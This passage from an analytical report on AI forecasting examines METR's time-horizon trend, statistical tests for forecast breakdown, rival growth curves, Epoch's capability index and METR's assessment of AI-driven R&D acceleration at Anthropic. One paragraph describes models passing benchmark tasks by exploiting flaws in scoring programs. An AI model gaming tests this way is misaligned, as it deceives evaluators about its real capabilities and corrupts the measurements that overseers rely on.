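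But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. In November 2025 the critic Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, one expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will fit the moderate scenario, but expect 23% of her colleagues to vote for the rapid one. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes for the rapid scenario, and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both could answer 23%, although the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of happening.

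The pseudonymous writer titotal raised the problem with the institute, then described it at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By early December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had asked experts to forecast a future vote because "rapid progress" has no objective test, while a vote produces a number that forecasts can be scored against. But forecasting the vote means predicting both what AI will be able to do and how people will describe it.

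Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest option. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until 2032. Someone who expected almost no progress still had to choose it, and calling it "slow" may have made faster progress seem normal. One of the paper's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists who disagreed this much about what AI could already do may have given the same answer for different reasons.

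Wording can change forecasts enormously. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Tiny probabilities are unusually hard to elicit, so benchmark forecasts are unlikely to change as much with wording. Even so, in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for two similar milestones were decades apart, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact year 2054.

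## METR's time-horizon trend: how to tell that a model has stopped forecasting well

In March 2025 METR fitted a line to the time horizons of leading AI systems since 2019 and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months. For a model released 11 months later, METR measured a horizon almost four times as long as the line predicts. Progress had probably sped up, but METR also changed its tasks and corrected its calculations in the meantime. Most statistical tests also have little power with only a handful of new models, and together these problems make it hard to say exactly when a forecaster should have stopped trusting the line.

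### How METR fits the trend

METR usually runs each AI system eight times on each task before fitting its success curve. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, such as crosswords of different sizes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each task in a family of $n$ tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

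METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the horizon of model $i$, $t_i$ its release date, and $e_i$ its distance from the line in doublings. The fitted $a$ and $b$ minimize the sum of the squared distances, and the doubling time is $1/b$.

In the original version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 11 frontier models and got a doubling time of 212 days. They resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, and got a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. This interval describes the slope of the past trend and can't be used to judge how close the next model should be to the line, because a new model can be well above or below the line even if the slope is exactly right.

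Kwa and colleagues used the line to forecast when the first system would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031. This date depends much more on the line's slope than on its level. By their calculation, halving the horizons would delay it by about seven months, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by almost five years. They also reported a sign that the slope was getting steeper, since the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. They thought this was too little data to extrapolate from, and suggested a formal test for a change in slope if the faster growth continued.

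### A year of errors

The simplest way to turn the trend into a forecast is to start from the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025 and has a measured horizon of 60 minutes. With the 207-day doubling time from a later version of the paper, the forecast for a model released $t$ days later is $60 \cdot 2^{t/207}$ minutes.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Error in doublings |
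|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 121 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 | 101 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 214 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 320 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 719 | +1.9 |

All five forecasts are too low, and the errors mostly grow with time. The line doesn't reach 719 minutes until March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 came out.

All five forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated time horizon, so five misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. METR's 95% interval for that horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true horizon was 85 minutes, every error is half a doubling smaller.

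The later measurements are uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even so, the trend line's forecast of 3.2 hours is below the whole interval. The intervals also overstate the uncertainty about growth, because much of the error is common to all models. If METR picked tasks that AI systems find easy for their length, every horizon is too long, but the ratio between two horizons changes less. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon.

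The table also mixes older and newer data. The first four measurements date from January 2026, while the last was made after a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. With the same correction, the errors for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 might be as low as 0.7 and 0.8 doublings.

The 207-day doubling time wasn't available in March 2025, but using the original 212 days barely changes the forecast for Opus 4.6, from 191 minutes to 186. Even with 171 days, the fast end of the original interval, the forecast is 244 minutes, which is still 1.6 doublings too low.

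Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend, so a forecast that starts from it is higher than the fitted line. A rough refit of the original horizons puts the line at about 40 minutes on 24 February 2025. With a 212-day doubling time, the line reaches 167 hours in October 2029, consistent with the paper's central estimate of late 2029. The next table compares this line with METR's measurements on the original tasks (version 1.0) and on the larger set METR introduced in January 2026 (version 1.1).

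| Model | Fitted line (minutes) | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Error in doublings | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47 | 94 | +1.0 | 121 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53 | 86 | +0.7 | 101 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 138 | +1.0 | 214 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 289 | +1.6 | 320 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 124 | none | | 719 | +2.5 |

Version 1.0 is the fairer test, because METR fitted the line to those tasks and forecasters in 2025 had no other figures. The simpler forecast also does much better on version 1.0. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes, it is off by only 0.5 doublings for o3, 0.2 for Opus 4 and 0.5 for GPT-5, though the error rises to 1.0 for Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) therefore reasonably described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

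### Refitting the line and checking its intervals

Economists call it a forecast breakdown when a model's out-of-sample errors are larger than its past fit would suggest. One possible cause is a structural break, a change in the process that produces the data. Several tests can help a forecaster notice a breakdown, and they differ in what they require and which breakdowns they miss.

The most basic is to refit the line at successive origins, as Ang and colleagues did with their inflation models. If $\hat a_T$ and $\hat b_T$ describe the line fitted at origin $T$, the error for the next model is

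$$e_{T+1} = \log_2 h_{T+1} - (\hat a_T + \hat b_T\, t_{T+1})$$

Refitting also produces a series of doubling times, but these can be a poor way to detect a change in the trend. On version 1.0, the doubling time fitted to all models since 2019 fell only from 212 days in March 2025 to 196 by the end of the year, well within the original interval. A fit to only the models since 2024 gave 109 days. The few models from 2019 to 2022 strongly influence the slope because their dates are far from the others, so five new models can't move it much. A line through only recent models reacts faster, but it may rest on half a dozen points and change a lot with each release.

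Interval coverage requires a prediction interval for each new model. For a straight line through $n$ past models, this is

$$\hat y \pm c\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast, $s$ is the typical distance of past models from the line, $\bar t$ is their average release date and $c$ sets the coverage (1.38 for an 80% interval with 11 models). In the rough refit, $s$ is about 0.6 doublings, so the 80% interval extends about 0.9 doublings either way. Three of the four version 1.0 results are outside it, and so are all five version 1.1 results, though one only just.

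With so few results, checking coverage can detect only a severe failure. Suppose a forecaster raises an alarm if two or fewer of five results fall inside their 80% intervals. If the errors are independent, a sound forecasting model triggers this alarm 6% of the time, and one whose intervals now contain only half the results triggers it 50% of the time. With ten results and an alarm at five or fewer inside, those chances are 3% and 62%.

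Published uncertainty bands are often unsuitable for this test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits trend lines to METR's data, resampling the models to get a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The band covers uncertainty in the fitted line but omits the scatter of individual models around it and the uncertainty in METR's tasks. More than 10% of new models should therefore fall outside the band even if the trend hasn't changed.

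### Adding up the errors

Coverage ignores how large the misses are and whether they go in the same direction. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses both. To detect a model that forecasts too low, one version keeps a running total:

$$C_k = \max\left(0,\; C_{k-1} + \frac{e_k}{s} - 0.5\right), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The test divides each new error by the typical error size, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, so small errors don't build up. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the total passes 4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 340 releases on average.

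For the original fitted line on version 1.0, the totals are 1.2, 1.8, 3.0 and 5.1, so the alarm comes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On version 1.1, the total reaches 5.0 with GPT-5, released in August 2025, but METR didn't publish those figures until January 2026, so nobody could have raised the alarm in August. If the forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes instead, the total passes 4 only with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

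The errors aren't independent, because they are all measured from the same trend line. If that line starts 0.6 doublings too low, each release adds 0.5 to the CUSUM total, and the alarm goes off at the ninth release even though the doubling time is right. An alarm shows a persistent bias, but the forecaster still has to work out whether the line's level or its slope is wrong. Errors that keep growing suggest that the slope is wrong.

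Suppose a frontier model comes out every 70 days and the true doubling time drops from 207 days to 104. Without noise, the total passes 4 at the fifth release, almost a year after the drop. If the doubling time drops only to 165 days, the total is still below 4 after ten releases. So with five to ten models, the test can detect a halving of the doubling time but will often miss a smaller change.

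### Comparing new errors with old ones

The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi devised a test specifically for forecast breakdown. It subtracts the average in-sample loss from each out-of-sample loss. With squared error as the loss, the difference, known as the surprise loss, is

$$SL_k = e_k^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat e_i^2$$

where the $\hat e_i$ are the distances of the original models from the fitted line. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a large positive ratio indicates a breakdown.

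In the rough refit, the in-sample loss is about 0.28. The four squared errors on version 1.0 average 1.24, and subtracting the in-sample loss leaves an average surprise loss of about 0.95. Its standard error is 0.42, which gives a ratio of 2.25, just short of the 2.35 needed for a one-sided 5% test with four results. On version 1.1, the five errors give a ratio of 2.8, above the required 2.1. The full test also allows for uncertainty in the in-sample average, which lowers both ratios.

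A small positive surprise loss is normal, because the fitted line is the one that best matches the old data. With these 11 models, an out-of-sample loss of about 0.43 would be normal.

The test works on such small samples only if the errors are large. By a rough calculation, it has about an even chance of detecting forecasts that are too low by a constant 1.1 doublings with five new models, or 0.7 doublings with ten. It also doesn't indicate what to use instead.

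### Comparing the line with a rival

A poor forecast may still be the best one available. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced, compares two sets of forecasts of the same results. For each result, it takes the difference between their losses,

$$d_k = e_k^2 - r_k^2$$

where $r_k$ is the rival's error, and then divides the average difference by its standard error.

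The 104-day doubling time from the 2024 models is a natural alternative to the 207-day line because it appeared in the same paper. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it gives forecasts of 84, 107, 179, 370 and 602 minutes. Its errors on version 1.1 are +0.5, −0.1, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.3 doublings, which are smaller in size than the 207-day line's errors for all five models.

Even so, the ratio is only 2.0, while a two-sided 5% test with five results requires 2.8. Opus 4.6 accounts for more than half of the rival's advantage, but such a large difference also inflates the standard error. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, the ratio is 2.9 and the difference is significant, so a forecaster who chooses the error measure after seeing the results can change the test's outcome. If five more models showed the same average difference and spread in squared errors, the ratio would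 be 2.8 and the test would require only 2.3. With ten models, the test could therefore confirm a difference this large, but it would easily miss a small one.

Hindsight also makes this rival easy to pick. In March 2025, the 104-day line was based on a few models from one unusually fast year, so the paper's warning against extrapolating it was sensible.

### False alarms from checking after every release

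A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the forecaster runs it once. If she reruns it on all the accumulated errors after each of ten releases and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. With ten unrelated tests, it would be 40%. Trying several kinds of test and reporting whichever one is significant raises the chance further.

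Requiring significance at the 0.5% level at each of the ten checks keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it takes longer to detect a real change. A CUSUM already allows for repeated checks, because the forecaster sets its threshold by how often she will accept a false alarm over a long series of releases. She still has to keep that threshold fixed once she starts seeing the errors.

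### A change in the world or in the ruler

None of these tests can tell whether AI systems improved faster or METR's measure changed. The measure has changed repeatedly since March 2025.

Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, as METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The two GPT-4 models' horizons fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR also moved its tests to different software, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

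METR corrected its success curves in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model that still passes many of the longest tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made the estimated horizon too long.

Even after the correction, it is hard to measure a model near the limit of the tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. METR shows that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would fall from 11 hours 59 minutes to about nine hours despite the better performance, because the curve would no longer have to be flat enough to fit failures on easy tasks. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.) Also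 allowing for errors in the task lengths cuts it to 5 hours 20 minutes. The 207-day line's error for Opus 4.6 would then be 0.7 doublings instead of 1.9, assuming the starting value stays at 60 minutes. This adjustment is rough, but it is a good reason not to conclude from Opus 4.6 alone that the trend has broken down.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated, so analysts have to decide how to treat models whose horizons are too long for it to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out horizons above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but in a test of an old trend it also removes the models that may be furthest above the trend line. It would be better to keep these models and treat 16 hours as a lower bound on their horizons. If the forecast is four hours and the model's horizon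 is at least 16, the error is at least two doublings.

Cheating raises a similar problem. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR revised or removed some tasks partly for this reason. Suppose a model passes half of a set of eight-hour tasks, but cheats in two fifths of those passes. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 30%. With the slope from the earlier success-curve example ($\beta$ of 0.6), its horizon falls from eight hours to three. If newer models cheat more often, the rule for counting such runs can change the trend as well as individual results. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly on one of their tasks, but judged that this hadn't meaningfully affected the results.

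METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This figure comes from different, much longer tasks, so we can't safely conclude that progress has slowed compared with January's 89 days or sped up compared with the 131 days since 2023.

### Converting old forecasts to the new ruler

A forecaster can try to convert one version into another by using models that METR measured on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, did this for seven models, in an audit of evidence available by 12 August 2026. He fitted

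$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope of the relationship between the two versions. A slope of 1 would mean that version 1.1 multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's 131 and 89. The results agree partly because both calculations use many of the same measurements, but they show how much faster a trend can look even when progress hasn't sped up.

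The same conversion shortens the forecast's doubling time from 207 days to 172. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the errors become 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.6 doublings. Even with a slope of 1.390, the top of Costa's interval, the error for Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings. On these figures, the new tasks explain some of the miss, but probably not most of it. But the conversion is only an average, and GPT-5's horizon rose far more than it predicts.

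Seven models are too few to link the two versions precisely. Costa calculates that his comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. He therefore recommends choosing a group of models in advance, spread across the range of scores, and testing them on both versions whenever a benchmark changes.

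Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in his dataset came from METR's version 1.1. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so if the tasks favour recent models, all of them can be misleading in the same way. The dataset also can't show why progress sped up, because only seven of its 62 systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them.

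### Evidence from other measures

A real change in the pace of AI progress should also show up on other measures. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on a separate benchmark of machine learning tasks and finds a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026, shorter than in METR's original trend but longer than in its estimates since 2024. A single curve fits the WeirdML results well, so they support a faster pace than the original trend but don't show a recent change. The horizons also depend on language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

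A broader measure may not show the same jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, was at the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. But the AI critic Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model wasn't far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This might mean that progress was unusually fast in software, or that METR's measure exaggerates differences near its limit.

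METR also found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's report of 5 November 2026, which is based partly on unpublished results. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. The speed-up can't explain why the trend line was already too low for o3 and GPT-5, which came out before October 2025.

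Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This matters to anyone who used METR's trend to predict how much real work AI systems could do, because such a forecast can fail even if the trend continues perfectly on METR's own tasks. It isn't a fair test of forecasts about those tasks.

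### What to decide in advance

The forecaster should begin by writing down the trend's starting value and doubling time, the prediction intervals, the version of the tasks and the dates the forecast covers, and then leave them unchanged. She also needs to say which models count. Opus 4 has the smallest error in both tables, but its horizon was shorter than o3's, so a test that counted only record-setting models would leave it out.

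She should also save the data and the analysis code from that date. When METR revises its measurements, she can then score the forecast on the original version for as long as METR keeps publishing it, and separately on the new one. If METR stops publishing the original version, she should convert the forecast using models measured on both versions and widen its intervals to allow for uncertainty in the conversion. If too few models were measured on both, it's better to stop scoring the old forecast than to treat the new numbers as its outcomes.

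The alarm rule has to be set before the next AI model comes out. Under one reasonable rule, the alarm sounds when a CUSUM passes 4, provided that at least two AI models contribute and that the alarm still sounds under another defensible way of measuring the horizon. The CUSUM for the original line on version 1.0 passes 4 in November 2025. The extra conditions may delay a correct alarm by several months, which can be harmful if someone is using the forecast to plan safety measures. In that case, a lower threshold, such as 2.5, can be added to prompt a review without discarding the forecasting model. The CUSUM for the original line on version 1.0 passes 2.5 with GPT-5.

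Finally, a forecaster who drops the old trend line needs a replacement. On 29 January 2026, when METR published version 1.1, she could have restarted the 207-day line from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. This gives 409 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out a week later. That is 0.8 doublings too low, compared with 1.9 for the old line. Also switching to the new 89-day doubling time gives about 570 minutes, which is 0.3 doublings too low. Most of the improvement comes from the newer starting value, which she can adopt without believing that the pace has changed. The 89-day line did better here, but it would do worse if a short burst of progress had just ended. A forecaster who can't tell whether that has happened might commit in advance to the midpoint in doublings, about 480 minutes. She should also keep scoring the old line after replacing it, because if later models fall back towards it, the alarm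 was probably false.

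## Steady, slowing or speeding up: rival curves fitted to the same record

A forecaster who abandons an old trend line has to choose a new curve, and past data often don't determine which one. In early 2026, METR's time horizons supported at least three different forecasts. METR's own line implied steady exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve that was already flattening. *METR Time Horizons* accepted that the pace had recently picked up, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounted for a sizeable share of companies' computing spending.

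### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, all measured on the original 170 tasks. They fitted the curve

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the horizon of a model released on date $t$, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had tried an S-curve too, and had put this point far in the future.

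An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Here that point falls around June 2025, when the best horizons were roughly 100 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. The percentage growth rate has also halved by then, so the curve implies that doubling times were already twice as long in mid-2025 as at the start.

The two teams disagree largely because they measure error differently. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in minutes. In minutes, missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 10% adds about 190 to the total squared error, but predicting ten minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon adds only 25. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes.

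The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This measure favours the S-curve, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise squared error and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters to METR's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They present their curve as a plausible alternative and don't claim that it is a rigorous forecast.

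### Two technologies multiplied together

Their second model explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the capability of the base model and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both follow S-curves. Suppose two technologies each double a system's ability every year and their effects multiply, so that together they quadruple it. When the first levels off, ability only doubles each year, and when the second does too, growth stops unless a third technology arrives. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves.

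Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Even if one of the two forecasts had been exactly right, they would have looked equally good for the first five months after the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues also tried the same model with exponential curves for $b$ and $r$. Its average squared error was 2,875, compared with 204 for the version with S-curves, which they take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But with $\gamma_2$ close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's simple exponential, so if both were fitted by the same rule, its error couldn't be noticeably higher than METR's 340. It is more than eight times as high, which suggests that the errors depend on how each curve was fitted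 at least as much as on which curve is right.

### The models that came next

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset. METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks, about half a doubling above the S-curve's ceiling. That estimate has a wide margin of error, so it is weak evidence against the ceiling on its own. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, four days before the date on the paper. Even the lowest of METR's estimates for it, 320 minutes, is well above the ceiling.

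The model with two technologies, which predicts a slowdown, also forecast too little progress. METR's 207-day trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaches only about five hours in early July 2026, and the model was supposed to give nearly the same forecast until then. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring, so both forecasts were too low by more than one and a half doublings.

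This doesn't rule out a plateau. Refitting the S-curve to the new data could give a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and the new curve might fit just as well as the old one did. But the curve can be refitted this way indefinitely, so a forecast of slowing becomes testable only when its author commits to a level that horizons won't pass by some date. The June 2025 inflection point was close to being such a commitment, though the people who fitted the curve didn't intend it as one.

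### Epoch AI's broken line

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the alternative to steady growth is a steeper line. Ho and colleagues had fitted a single straight line to the best models' scores, which rose by 0.55 a year in the original units, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended to October 2028, the line implied a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Wide as it is, this interval doesn't include uncertainty about whether a straight line is the right curve.

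The simplest way to let the line bend is to join two straight lines at a date $\tau$:

$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

The score rises by $b$ a year before the break and by $b + c$ a year after it. An analyst can try every plausible break date $\tau$, fit the other parameters each time, and keep the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, placed the break in April 2024. After that, the score rose by roughly 15 points a year on the published scale, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

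The steeper line starts in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, although reasoning models are the usual explanation for the speed-up. The mismatch may come from fitting two joined lines, which can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, the fit could approximate the jump only by starting the steeper line before the models came out.

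Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the broken line with seven alternatives, including a single straight line, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a finite date), and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI refitted each curve to the data up to successive cutoff dates and scored its predictions for the six months after each cutoff.

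The separate lines did best overall on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves that bend upwards also did well on each measure, so the data weren't enough to determine the growth rate. A forecaster could reasonably have chosen either a steady fast line or a curve that kept accelerating, and the two soon give very different forecasts.

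A fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained hardest. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

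The public frontier has stayed on the faster line so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, a score of 167. Projecting from GPT-5 to that date, the faster rate of 15 points a year gives 166, the slower rate from before the break gives about 158, and the average rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives 161. Epoch AI had already seen the results from late 2025 when it estimated the faster rate, so only about nine months of the period test it. The faster rate held up over those months, but the single average rate was only 6 points too low.

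### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Public scores don't include data that companies keep private. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the ECI. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

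This estimate is partly based on three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published for its Haiku 5.5 model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

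Including unreleased models gives a more up-to-date picture but can distort comparisons over time. Suppose an analyst dates earlier models by their release and the latest ones by the end of training, three months before they would have come out. Twelve months of progress then seem to take nine, and growth looks a third faster even if the actual rate hasn't changed. METR's data did include at least one unreleased model from 2022, which helps, but a fair comparison has to treat models the same way throughout.

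The earlier period matters just as much, because 1.9 is a ratio. If an index rises by 10 points a year and then by 19, its growth has sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if the first period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points, the factor is only about 1.5. METR says its estimate may be too high because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally low. The estimate also depends on the method, and Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimates vary more between methods than the 95% interval suggests.

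### Was it AI, or more of everything?

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Even if individuals speed up that much, the company may move only twice as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments to run and may spend the saved time on less valuable work.

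The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that greater inputs explain much of the rise. Steady growth in inputs can't steepen the trend by itself, so the objection holds only if some input grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR's finding rules out only training compute, which leaves other inputs such as staff, data, and computing power for experiments. Anthropic certainly had the money for these. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

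METR partly agrees with the objection. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that it may have underestimated them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the rise but can't explain why it lasted. That seems right for a single burst of hiring, but it is less convincing if staff and experiments kept growing at a faster rate all year.

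Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR saw data on headcount, computing power, algorithmic efficiency and possible bottlenecks, and held about 15 interviews, but Anthropic heavily cut its roughly 100-page report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, so even full publication might not have ended the argument.

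### What forecasters had expected

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about this kind of acceleration. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting to estimate the probability of a threefold speed-up before 2029.

The definition relies on effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that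 in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They were then asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. With eight people, the median can easily stay about the same even when individuals change their forecasts a lot. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' below 0.5%.

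METR's result from Anthropic can't resolve the survey question, for several reasons:

- the survey asked about a factor of 3, which is above the whole 95% interval for Anthropic's index;
- it compared progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR's overall judgement compared it with March 2024 to October 2025;
- it required two years of fast growth, and Anthropic had about one;
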